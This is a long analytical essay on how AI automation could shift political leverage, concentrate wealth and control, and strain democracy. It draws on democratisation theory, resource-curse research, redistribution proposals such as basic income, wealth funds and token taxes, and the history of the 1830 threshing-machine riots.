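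British history fits the theory reasonably well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, and income inequality, which had been increasing, fell between 1871 and 1901. But the timing also fits other explanations. Elites' values may have changed, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but they consider the threat of revolution the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

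Elites can also use force, an option that Acemoglu and Robinson include in their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. Elites may have to concede democracy when nobody believes their promises and they would lose more from repression than from democracy. When miners protested against machines, the Mexican state turned to repression, while American authorities looked for new ways to compensate the miners, according to histories cited in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026).

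This theory doesn't require the poor to have jobs, since unemployed people can revolt too. It is good support for the claim that political rights depend on leverage, but weaker support for the claim that leverage depends on work.

### What automation changes

The theory depends on three quantities that AI could change: how much output a strike stops, what share of taxes ordinary people pay, and how many people a ruler needs to enforce orders.

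Strikes might become more powerful for some workers before they become useless. In Korinek and Suh's model of wages, the last tasks that only people can do limit how much the whole economy can produce, so the people who do them could stop it by striking. They might use that power only for themselves, though, and even workers in such a position can lose. In 1981 the US government dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike.

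The tax base would probably shift more gradually. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, and most of the rest came from people's earnings and spending. As income moved from wages to profits, governments would depend more on companies and less on workers.

AI could change enforcement before it changes most jobs. Police and soldiers can refuse orders. Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building during the coup of August 1991, which collapsed within days. AI could weaken this check by doing the work of police and soldiers, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out. AI also greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). A government could automate much of its surveillance while nearly everyone still had a job.

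Garfinkel expects full automation to weaken all these forms of leverage and to give elites more to fear from voters. Many people would depend on welfare, great wealth would seem to have little to do with merit, and redistribution would disrupt production less than it does now. Garfinkel would therefore bet against democracy in the long run, but warns against trusting any theory of democratisation too much.

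The essay also argues from history that democracy may not be permanent. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only the last two hundred. Witch-hunting in early modern Europe rose and vanished over about two centuries. But Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer, and nobody has counted how often a trend that survives for two centuries later reverses. The historical record therefore gives little more than a reason not to assume that democracy is permanent.

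### When would owners prefer repression?

Garfinkel worries that automation will make revolts easier to defeat. In a model by Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, automation makes revolts more likely, because workers have lower wages to lose and more capital to seize. A government that represents the owners can respond with public services or with repression. The more the economy automates, the more the government has to spend on services to keep workers from revolting, while repression costs a fixed share of output. As owners accumulate machines, they therefore eventually prefer repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak.

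The same reasoning applies to an existing democracy. Suppose voters tax owners' income at 40 percent. Owners could instead organise a coup and set up a repressive government, at a cost of 30 percent of total output and with a 5 percent chance of losing everything in a revolt. The table shows the percentage of total output that owners can expect to keep in each case, and how much they would keep if AI halved the cost of repression.

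| Owners' share of output | Kept under democracy | Kept if repression costs 30% of output | Kept if repression costs 15% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| 60% | 36 | 28.5 | 42.8 |
| 80% | 48 | 47.5 | 61.8 |
| 90% | 54 | 57 | 71.3 |

The more expensive kind of repression would use up three-quarters of owners' income when they receive 40 percent of output, but only a third when they receive 90 percent, which is less than they pay in tax. Owners start to prefer a coup when their share of output reaches about 81 percent, or about 41 percent if repression costs half as much. In this example, cheaper surveillance and policing could endanger democracy long before machines did nearly all the work.

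The table simplifies the model, in which owners also choose how much to automate, and its numbers can't be used to predict when any real country would be in danger. The model isn't based on data. It assumes that owners can organise a coup as a group and that voters always choose the highest tax they can collect. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr acknowledge that it leaves out lobbying and campaign contributions. Owners who can get low taxes that way have less reason to stage a coup.

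In one of their results, the point at which owners choose repression does not change when firms can create new tasks for people, which seems to count against pro-worker AI. This happens because the owners' government controls automation, and it responds to new tasks by automating more, until people do the same fraction of tasks as before. A democratic government that used new tasks to raise labour's share would move the economy up the table, towards the rows where owners have less to gain from a coup.

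### Inequality can do damage earlier

Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI’s Economic Peril*, warn that AI could increase inequality, which would weaken democracy and lead to policies that increase inequality further. This could happen even if people's work were still needed and no owners planned a coup. Their summary for Brookings, *AI’s economic peril to democracy* (2024), identifies two channels: wealthy people gain influence over policy, sometimes corruptly, and popular discontent grows, which helps populists. A sudden shock, such as AI displacing many workers at once, could speed up the cycle.

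In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Britain, by contrast, rising inequality led to democracy, which then reduced inequality. The two accounts are compatible, because discontent can force the elite to share power in an oligarchy and can turn voters against democratic institutions in a democracy. *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (2026) describes how those institutions once earned support through rising living standards, good jobs, public services and a real say in public affairs. On this view, a democracy could lose support even while most people still had work, if that work stopped improving their lives.

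Bell and Korinek think that policy can break the cycle. Alongside measures to help workers, they recommend reforms that would protect people's political influence whatever happened to their jobs: public campaign financing, limits on people moving between government and the industries it regulates, and letting citizens decide directly how to spend part of the public budget. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, also expects AI to strain advanced democracies, but argues that economic growth and capable governments may reduce the harm.

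### Is income from AI like income from oil?

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. A government funded by oil, which political scientists call a rentier state, gains little by educating its people or helping them prosper, because it doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have a stronger effect of the same kind, because oil eventually runs out and still needs workers to pump it. A common objection is that people will always want human teachers. They reply that a government with no use for educated workers has less reason to fund schools, even if parents may want human teachers.

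Oil money doesn't always have the same result. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers feared for their survival.

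People in Oman gained a great deal from a government that didn't depend on their taxes, apparently because the government feared a revolt. This suggests that people can have leverage without being economically necessary. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can take such concessions back, and that surveillance and armed drones may make revolt hopeless. The point about drones is serious, but it concerns policing and would apply equally in a country with full employment.

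### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross tested oil's effect on democracy, measured on a ten-point scale, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. The study allowed for factors including each country's income, religion and earlier score. Oil dependence as high as Nigeria's or Kuwait's lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, new oil exports worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income was $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

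Exports of food and other farm products didn't have this effect. That fits the idea that governments become less accountable when they can do without their people, because farming employs many people and brings governments less direct revenue than oil does. But when Ross tested the mechanism directly, taxation explained only part of the pattern. Adding taxation to the analysis reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent, and adding military spending reduced it by 6 percent.

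Oil countries may also differ from others for reasons that have nothing to do with oil. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) explains that conflict and bad government can drive away other industries and leave a country dependent on its underground resources. Comparing each country only with itself at different times removes the effect of anything about the country that stays the same. Ross also tried this, and reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

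Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made such comparisons with data going back to 1800 and found no evidence that natural resources hinder democracy. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the income from oil until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries gained control of it.

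If Andersen and Ross are right that oil helped autocrats once the income reached the state, it matters who receives the income from AI. Most of it currently goes to private companies. The comparison with oil works best for a state that owns its AI industry or taxes it heavily. Where companies keep the profits, a government may need its citizens less, but power could pass to the companies' owners rather than to the government.

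Researchers still disagree, but the evidence is stronger for some claims than others. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) considers it robustly established that petroleum helps authoritarian governments survive. This claim is narrower than saying that oil destroys democracies, and it doesn't hold everywhere. In Latin America, dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it, according to work by Thad Dunning cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*

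### Norway and Botswana

Existing institutions seem to make a large difference. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable bureaucracy and little corruption. It put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

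Norway was already well governed and fairly rich, but Botswana was one of the poorest countries when it became independent in 1966. It held competitive elections from the start, before it began to mine diamonds. By the 1990s it depended more on non-fuel minerals than any other country, and they were worth 35 percent of its national output. It has remained a democracy, and when the governing party finally lost an election in 2024, it handed over power peacefully.

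Drago and Laine propose that we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when governments' revenues look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo than those of the average rich country. Norway is a good reason not to rely on this test, because oil provides about 30 percent of its government's revenue and Norwegians haven't lost control of their government.

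But the evidence from these countries covers only governments that need their people less than usual, so it can't show what would happen if people's work had no value. Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults work. Even the states most dependent on oil have needed people to run the ministries, the army and the oil wells.

### Pensioners and votes

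Pensioners can't go on strike and armies don't want to conscript them, yet politicians in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions. Britain's policy is to raise the state pension every year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest, and governments led by both main parties have kept it. Pensioners have this influence largely because they vote in large numbers, and a vote counts the same however much the voter produces.

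This is a problem for the strongest version of the intelligence curse. Drago and Laine themselves give two reasons why powerful actors care about ordinary people: people bring in money, and they can affect who holds power through votes or threats. Automation could remove the financial reason without taking away anyone's vote. Anyone who argues that governments would then neglect their citizens has to explain why elections would stop working.

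Pensioners are good evidence that a group can have power without producing anything, but not that a whole population could. Most workers expect to become pensioners and have parents who already are, so pensioners have allies whose work the economy needs. If nobody's work were needed, there would be no such allies.

Governments obey elections because a president who loses and refuses to leave needs officials, judges and soldiers to go along with it. If enough of them refuse, the president has to go. So the power of the vote does depend on people's work being needed, but only the work of a fairly small number of people in government, the courts and the security forces. A country could automate its farms and factories and keep this protection, or lose it while those industries still employed millions.

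### Winning democracy and keeping it

People who want to keep democracy start from a stronger position than people who want to win it. They have political parties, courts and an elected government that commands the police, and they only need to stop anyone from taking these away. Without democracy, an elite controls the police and the treasury, and people have to persuade it that sharing power is better than fighting. Acemoglu and Robinson assumed in their 2000 model that elites can't withdraw the vote once they have granted it, since it is difficult to exclude people who have already formed parties.

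Acemoglu and Robinson's *Theory of Political Transitions* mentions many Latin American coups whose specific aim was to reduce redistribution. Long-established democracies can be at risk too. Older theories said that democracy was at risk mainly in poor countries that had adopted it recently, but AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* points out that these theories did not fit the United States after 2016. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that AI could concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy is left.

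Still, the research on oil suggests that keeping democracy is easier than winning it. If so, the loss of leverage would be most serious for people in today's autocracies. If their rulers can do without their work and easily suppress any revolt, these people may lose the leverage that others used to win the vote. Existing democracies would have more time to write protections into law.

### Is partial replacement enough?

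Garfinkel's argument and the intelligence curse are mostly about a world in which machines do nearly everything. Until then, employers and governments would still need many people. The oil evidence gives no reason to think that a well-governed democracy would fail just because a third of its revenue came from AI.

Partial replacement can still do political harm. It can increase inequality and discontent, as Bell and Korinek argue, and it can remove the people whose jobs let them restrain a government. The second danger doesn't depend on how many people AI replaces overall. An army or secret police employs a small part of the workforce, so replacing most of its staff would barely affect a country's labour share.

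Policies that make nurses and electricians more valuable would help limit inequality but would do very little about automated policing. To preserve the protection that human enforcement provides, a government would need separate rules, such as requiring that people who are free to refuse unlawful orders make arrests and command armed units. These rules would deliberately give up some efficiency, because the protection comes from a ruler having to persuade many people.

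## Who gains economic power, and would sharing the income be enough?

Rules about who makes arrests don't determine who owns the machines. AI could shift income from workers to owners without any change in the law. The political effect would depend on who those owners are and what they control.

Economic power can concentrate in three ways. Income can move from labour to capital, wealth can collect in fewer households, and a few people can gain control of AI companies and the computing power those companies need. Each can happen without the others. For example, if every citizen owned an equal share of the robots, labour's share of national income could fall to zero and incomes would still be equal. A country whose workers kept most of the income could still depend on a single company for its AI.

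### Income and wealth

Suppose the richest 1 percent of people receive 10 percent of all labour income and 40 percent of all capital income. Their share of total income then depends on what fraction of all income comes from labour.

| Labour share | Richest 1 percent's income from work | Their income from capital | Their share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 16 | 22% |
| 40% | 4 | 24 | 28% |
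| 0% | 0 | 40 | 40% |

As the labour share of income drops from 60 to 40 percent, the richest receive a larger share of income even though they own no larger share of the capital than before. Everyone else's share of income falls from 78 to 72 percent, but if output doubled in the meantime, their income would still rise by 85 percent.

The example probably understates the effect, because the assets that AI makes more valuable have fewer owners than wealth in general. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) compare Gini coefficients, which run from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Property, usually a home, makes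 up about half of what the poorest half own, and a cheap house doesn't help produce AI or robots.

Ordinary savers also can't buy into many of the fastest-growing companies because they are private. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Large fortunes have grown quickly too. *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026) quotes a New York Times article in which the economist Gabriel Zucman estimates that nineteen households added $1.8 trillion to their wealth in two years.

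Economic power is still fairly dispersed compared with the concentration people fear. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output and that global income inequality is falling.

### Control without ownership

People can control far more than they own. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, gives the example of an investor who buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion in total but is entitled to only about 30 percent of their profits.

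Special voting rights can also separate control of a company from ownership of it. Meta's class B shares carry ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg holds enough of them to control most of the votes while owning a much smaller part of the company. At Anthropic, a trust can elect most of the board.

Such arrangements can protect a company's mission from investors who want quicker profits. They also mean the public could own most of a company without being able to direct it. Natalia Renta, of Americans for Financial Reform, describes a wider trend in which technology executives and venture capitalists have won changes to state corporate law. These changes strengthen insiders and make it harder for other shareholders, such as pension funds, to hold those insiders accountable.

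Control of computing power is concentrated for a different reason, its cost. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which computing power produces better models, which attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. University researchers who can't afford that computing power may be unable to check what the companies claim about their systems. Production further up the supply chain is even more concentrated. When Carvalho wrote in early 2025, one company in Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's advanced processors, and one Dutch company made the machines that print them.

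### From market power to political power

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explains how such positions could turn into political power. Carvalho calls losing control of AI a genuine concern but sets it aside to focus on "who controls those who control the AI". The essay explores a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and gives no probability for it.

In this story, the American government wants to stay ahead of China and needs growth to pay for pensions and health care, so it exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy, copyright and data. It also helps finance them, protects their models from theft and perhaps limits competition so that the leaders can advance faster. With cheap capital and light regulation, these companies can then buy up suppliers and customers.

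AI suppliers can also take other firms' profits without buying the firms. Suppose a firm pays its staff $100 million a year for work that AI can do for $60 million. It dismisses the staff and reorganises around the AI. Going back would now cost $130 million in the first year, because the firm would have to recruit and train people again. A sole supplier can therefore charge almost $130 million before human staff would be cheaper. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it depends on suppliers being few or acting together. If a rival offers the same AI for $60 million and switching costs $5 million, the first supplier can charge no more than $65 million.

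Carvalho then describes several ways for AI companies to gain political influence. They can spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion. As income tax revenue falls, the government has to agree new taxes with them, which gives them a say in what it pays for. A company that supplies much of a country's cognitive work could also stop supplying it. This would be the equivalent of a national strike, except that the power to withhold work would belong to the owners of the machines instead of to workers. The company could also quietly give a disfavoured customer worse AI agents, and the customer might never be able to prove it.

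The threat is weaker if good AI is cheap. Carvalho thought this had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open model in January 2025. If anyone can run such a model, no supplier can cut them off. Profits might then go to companies that build products on top of the models, much as Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment. Those companies could become very powerful too, but Carvalho thinks they are unlikely to absorb so much of the economy.

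The first step is also less certain than the essay implies. A government that finances AI companies, guards their secrets and decides which of them may compete could end up controlling them. That would also concentrate power, but the remedy would be limits on the state, whereas Carvalho mainly proposes competition policy. Under American antitrust law, regulators now mostly consider whether a merger would harm consumers. Carvalho wants them also to consider how much of the economy a person or company would control, which is closer to the law's original aim. Senator John Sherman, defending the antitrust act of 1890, said that Americans "should not endure a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of necessities.

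### Why data centres give companies a stake in politics

*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science paper, argues that demand for computing power has concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets. According to the paper, this has strengthened the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. The paper predicts that AI's effects on labour and capital will strain democracy unless governments gradually adopt new policies.

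Fixed assets plausibly matter because their owners can't take them elsewhere. A software company can move its headquarters if a government raises taxes, but a company that has spent $10 billion on a data centre remains subject to local taxes, electricity prices and planning rules. That makes it like the landowners in Garfinkel's account of democratisation, who had more to fear from voters than industrialists did.

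Spending on lobbying has grown. The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* reports that OpenAI's lobbying spending grew sevenfold between 2023 and 2024, and that large technology companies together were spending $400,000 a day lobbying Congress by the first half of 2025. OpenAI had only just begun to lobby, so its increase was from a small base, and spending doesn't measure how often the companies got what they wanted.

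Companies can also want regulation. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* raises the concern that lawmakers who lack expertise may ask the leading AI firms to help write the rules, which then keep out smaller competitors. *AI monopolies*, a study in Economic Policy, warns that one or two providers could come to control a significant part of the economy and shape regulation to suit themselves. It recommends equal rules for AI, other software and human service providers, particularly on liability. If an accountant has to pay for mistakes and an AI supplier doesn't, the exemption works like a subsidy for replacing accountants.

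### Would complementary AI spread power?

AI that raises the value of people's work would keep more income with workers, and work is much more evenly distributed than capital. In the example above, if the labour share stays at 60 percent, the richest 1 percent still receive 22 percent of income. The effect on control is less clear, because one company could sell the aircraft mechanics all three tools from the first section. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that new firms can invent applications but often depend on a few established companies for the infrastructure.

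Suppose an airline mechanic's work is worth $80,000 a year without an AI assistant and $110,000 with one, and the assistant costs $5,000 to supply. If many companies sell assistants, the price will be close to $5,000, and the mechanic and the airline will share a gain of about $25,000. A monopolist could charge almost $30,000 and take nearly all of that gain. AI that complements workers makes their work more valuable, but how much of the extra value reaches them depends on competition between suppliers.

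The monopolist can't take the first $80,000, however, because the mechanic can work without the tool. If AI had replaced the mechanics, the airline might have none to fall back on. This advantage over replacement lasts only while people keep their skills, and Carvalho worries that they won't. A student who reads that AI now beats 85 percent of human programmers, up from 50 percent, has less reason to learn programming. The next group of programmers is then weaker, so the same AI beats even more of them and firms adopt it more widely. Carvalho suggests this as a possible mechanism but hasn't measured it.

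Complementary AI can also spread power within organisations. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such organisations have to persuade many people that their work is at least acceptable. If AI does the work, a few executives can act without persuading anyone. If AI complements employees instead, the organisation still needs them, and they can object, resign or tell the public regardless of who owns the shares.

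Complementarity would therefore help most with the division of income, somewhat with control within companies, and very little with how few companies there are, so competition policy would still be necessary.

### Automate everything and share the proceeds?

The main alternative is to let firms automate whatever they like and have governments share out the gains. Premise 5 is that this would work less well.

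Sharing the income from AI can make up for lost wages only if there is enough of it to share. If an AI replaces a $100,000 worker at a cost of $95,000, the saving is only $5,000, which can't replace the worker's salary. Dwarkesh Patel raised this possibility in a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, calling it the "messy middle", a term from the policy researcher Molly Kinder. Trammell thought the window for this was fairly narrow, since technology that could automate so many jobs would probably also make the economy grow fast. Imas was more concerned about gradual job losses. Telephone exchanges took about twenty years to replace their operators, who mostly found other work at lower pay, and a decline this slow may never seem urgent enough to prompt a response.

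If AI does make a country much richer, there are several ways to share the money.

**Basic income** gives everyone the same regular payment. Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020, proposed $1,000 a month for every American adult. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling estimates that this would cost over $3 trillion a year, and that a later plan by Sam Altman would cost about $3.6 trillion. Yang's payment would help most people, but an aircraft mechanic who earned the median wage and lost their job would get back only about 15 percent of their pay.

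Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, would spend the money on jobs instead. For about $1.5 trillion, the government could fund 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, in areas such as disability care and school counselling. Eight million American pupils attend schools without a counsellor. Unlike people who receive a basic income, these workers would have some bargaining power because families would notice if they stopped work, though their wages would still come from the same public budget.

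**Public wealth funds and capital grants** share ownership as well as income. A fund invests on behalf of the public and can pay dividends, as Alaska's does, while a capital grant gives each person assets of their own. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per person and could pay everyone $12,000 a year if it earned 4 percent after inflation. Paying 340 million Americans that much each year would require a fund of about $100 trillion, more than three times annual US economic output. A country would need decades to build such a fund unless it took large stakes in companies before they became valuable.

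A public fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't, which would reduce one advantage of the rich. But its income would depend on the market. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that when a few AI companies account for much of the stock market, a fall in their value hurts ordinary portfolios and retirement accounts, and that slower growth alone could cause such a fall. A fund meant to protect people from AI would probably own a lot of AI shares, so it should do well if AI replaces workers and badly if AI disappoints. It would be reasonable insurance against losing a job to AI, but poor protection against a crash that causes a recession.

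**Token taxes** raise money from the use of AI. Language models process text in small units called tokens, and AI companies usually charge business customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage to that bill. With a 10 percent tax, a company that charged $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud companies would check how many tokens the AI company had sold. If the check failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, auditors would examine the system from the inside.

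Irwin and colleagues compare the token tax with other taxes on automation. A levy triggered by layoffs is hard to audit, and they think higher corporation tax carries more risk for innovation. They rate the token tax as easy to audit and low-risk, but they ask researchers to study it. They also acknowledge unsolved problems, such as companies that run models on their own computers.

Their version of the token tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A person who paid for a chatbot at home would pay the tax, but an accounting firm that used AI in place of its accountants would not. The tax is therefore poorly suited to correcting the tax advantage that machines have over workers, which is one of the paper's reasons for taxing robots. It would also raise less than a tax that covered business use. A 10 percent tax would pay for Yang's basic income only if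 consumers spent $30 trillion a year on AI, about as much as the American economy now produces. At the tax rates governments are likely to choose soon, a token tax could pay for at most part of such a programme.

### Will ownership keep concentrating?

Trammell and Patel think that much heavier taxes on capital will eventually be necessary. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because capital needed people to use it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the hammers, accumulating capital will no longer have this effect.

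Suppose one family has $10 million that grows by 8 percent a year and another has $100,000 that grows by 5 percent. The first starts out 100 times richer and is about 400 times richer after fifty years. In the past, poorer families could catch up by working, and new entrepreneurs competed with rich families. Full automation would end both. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the heirs of whoever was richest at the transition and saved the most, unless governments taxed capital at high and progressive rates. Because investment can move abroad, the tax would have to be close to global. If capital earned 5 percent a year, investors who put all new money into a lower-tax country would take about a decade to have twice as much there as in a higher-tax one. At 100 percent, they would take a year.

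In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) doubts both the forecast and the remedy. Labour's share of income can reach zero only if machines substitute perfectly for people or investment stays profitable however much capital already exists. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes existing machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, new machines have to earn 33 percent a year forever. Albrecht thinks capital's share might instead settle at 70 or 80 percent.

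This matters more for growth theory than for the distribution of power. If capital's share were 80 percent, the richest 1 percent in the earlier example would receive 34 percent of all income, compared with 40 percent if labour's share were zero.

The objection to the tax is more serious. Say savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax. Without a tax, they pay for any machine that earns at least 5 percent. With a tax of 50 percent, a machine has to earn at least 10 percent before tax, so nobody builds the ones that would earn between 5 and 10. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. A global agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less.

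Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but still support it. Albrecht's point about wages is strongest while people still earn them and has little force once wages hardly matter. The tax revenue could also make up for some of the lost wages. A capital tax therefore looks more suitable for a fully automated economy than for the decades before it, when taxes on land or consumption would do less harm to workers. Natural resources account for only about 5 percent of income, so a tax on them could not raise very much.

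A consumption tax can pay for generous transfers without discouraging saving, but ownership keeps concentrating. Trammell and Patel want to redistribute capital itself, because they care about who holds "real power" as well as who can afford what. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that inequality as such is not a problem, because if everyone is rich and safe, it hardly matters that somebody else owns a galaxy. But he grants that enough wealth soon becomes power. He also objects that Trammell and Patel simply assume governments will be able to tax the owners and property rights will survive.

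### Could the recipients stop it being withdrawn?

A basic income gives people less leverage than necessary work does, because a government that stops paying it saves money, while an employer who stops paying necessary workers loses their work. Mowshowitz writes that redistribution to people without leverage is charity, and Carvalho concludes that elites will have no incentive to fund a basic income once they no longer need workers.

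The charity would at least be cheap. If the economy produced $8 million per worker, as in the earlier illustration of Restrepo's argument, paying each worker $80,000 would take 1 percent of output. Owners would have little reason to resist paying so little, but they would also lose nothing by refusing. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Votes can protect a payment for decades, as they have for British pensioners, but only while elections still decide who governs.

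The schemes differ in how much would have to go wrong before people lost the money.

| Scheme | Income it secures | How someone could withdraw it | What recipients could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Regular, but well below most wages at the levels proposed | An ordinary budget vote, or inflation if payments don't keep up | Vote; nearly everyone has a reason to defend it |
| Publicly funded jobs | A full wage for those who have one | An ordinary budget vote | Vote or strike |
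| Public wealth fund | Potentially large, but slow to build and dependent on markets | Change the dividend or spend the fund | Vote; they have no assets of their own |
| Shares owned by individuals | Depends on the grant and on markets | Confiscate, tax or dilute the shares | Go to court, and vote as shareholders if the shares allow it |
| Token tax | None directly; it pays for other programmes | Repeal the tax or spend the money elsewhere | Vote |

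Individual shares have the strongest legal protection, since a government that takes property from millions of people has to do so openly. But people can sell their shares, and in a fully automated economy, a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people spend their capital. If a founder keeps most of the votes, as at Meta, ordinary shares give people an income but little influence over the company.

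A public fund could own enough voting shares to influence AI companies, but the government would cast the votes. Citizens would depend on the government both for their income and for control of the companies, much as people do in oil states. An independent board could reduce this danger, as long as politicians can't easily replace it.

None of these schemes gives people as much leverage as work that others need, and all of them rely on other protections. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* draws on research that identifies civil society, the rule of law and well-organised political parties as such protections. Trammell and Patel suggest that power may also come from the ability to destroy. They note that people who no longer got exercise at work started going to the gym, and suggest that societies that lose labour's leverage might likewise find some artificial way to keep power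 widely distributed. They don't say what it would be, and they think trying to keep labour necessary forever is hopeless.

Even if people's work doesn't stay valuable forever, another thirty years would be long enough to build a fund. Bell and Korinek favour starting with policies to augment workers and turning to other ways of distributing income if disruption grows. Irwin and colleagues likewise want governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to. Sharing the income therefore works best alongside steering AI towards complementing people.

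### Countries without AI companies

Most people live outside the countries where the income to be shared would be earned. A Kenyan accountant who loses work to an American model has no vote in the United States and would receive nothing from an American fund. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end with full automation, because a country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital it already had.

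Ordinary company taxes would not help much. Carvalho explains that an AI company can place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local subsidiaries for using it, so little profit appears in the countries where its customers live. The token tax has an advantage because each country would tax the AI its own residents use, wherever the model runs.

It would still need cloud companies, most of them foreign, to help count the tokens. And if Carvalho is right about the power to refuse service, a government with only one supplier would have to worry that the supplier might cut off access if it raised the tax. Carvalho recommends that advanced economies outside the United States develop their own AI systems. Countries that can't afford to will have more freedom to tax AI if they can choose among several suppliers.

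## Does displacement by machines make societies less stable?

A warning that job losses from automation threaten stability can refer to four different dangers: political violence, votes for parties that reject the established ones, the erosion of democratic rules such as independent courts, and private harms such as family breakdown and early death. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, voting for a radical party is legal and peaceful, and someone who dies early after losing a job may never have threatened the government. Most of the research concerns threshing machines, industrial robots and office computers, so it can only suggest what AI might do.

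### Threshing machines and riots

Farm labourers in Kent began rioting in August 1830. More than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities followed across 45 counties, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Labourers had earned up to half of their winter income by threshing (beating grain loose from its husks). A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer of them.

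In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had machines. Riots took place in 13.6 percent of the parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with one.

That comparison could mislead, for example if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with less clay had been no more prone to unrest than others before the machines spread, but by 1830 they had more machines and more riots. This is good evidence that the machines were a cause of the riots.

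The size of the effect is much less certain. The soil method implies about 6.4 extra riots for every recorded machine. With roughly 600 recorded machines, that would be more than 3,800 riots, more than actually took place. The likely explanation is that the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them.

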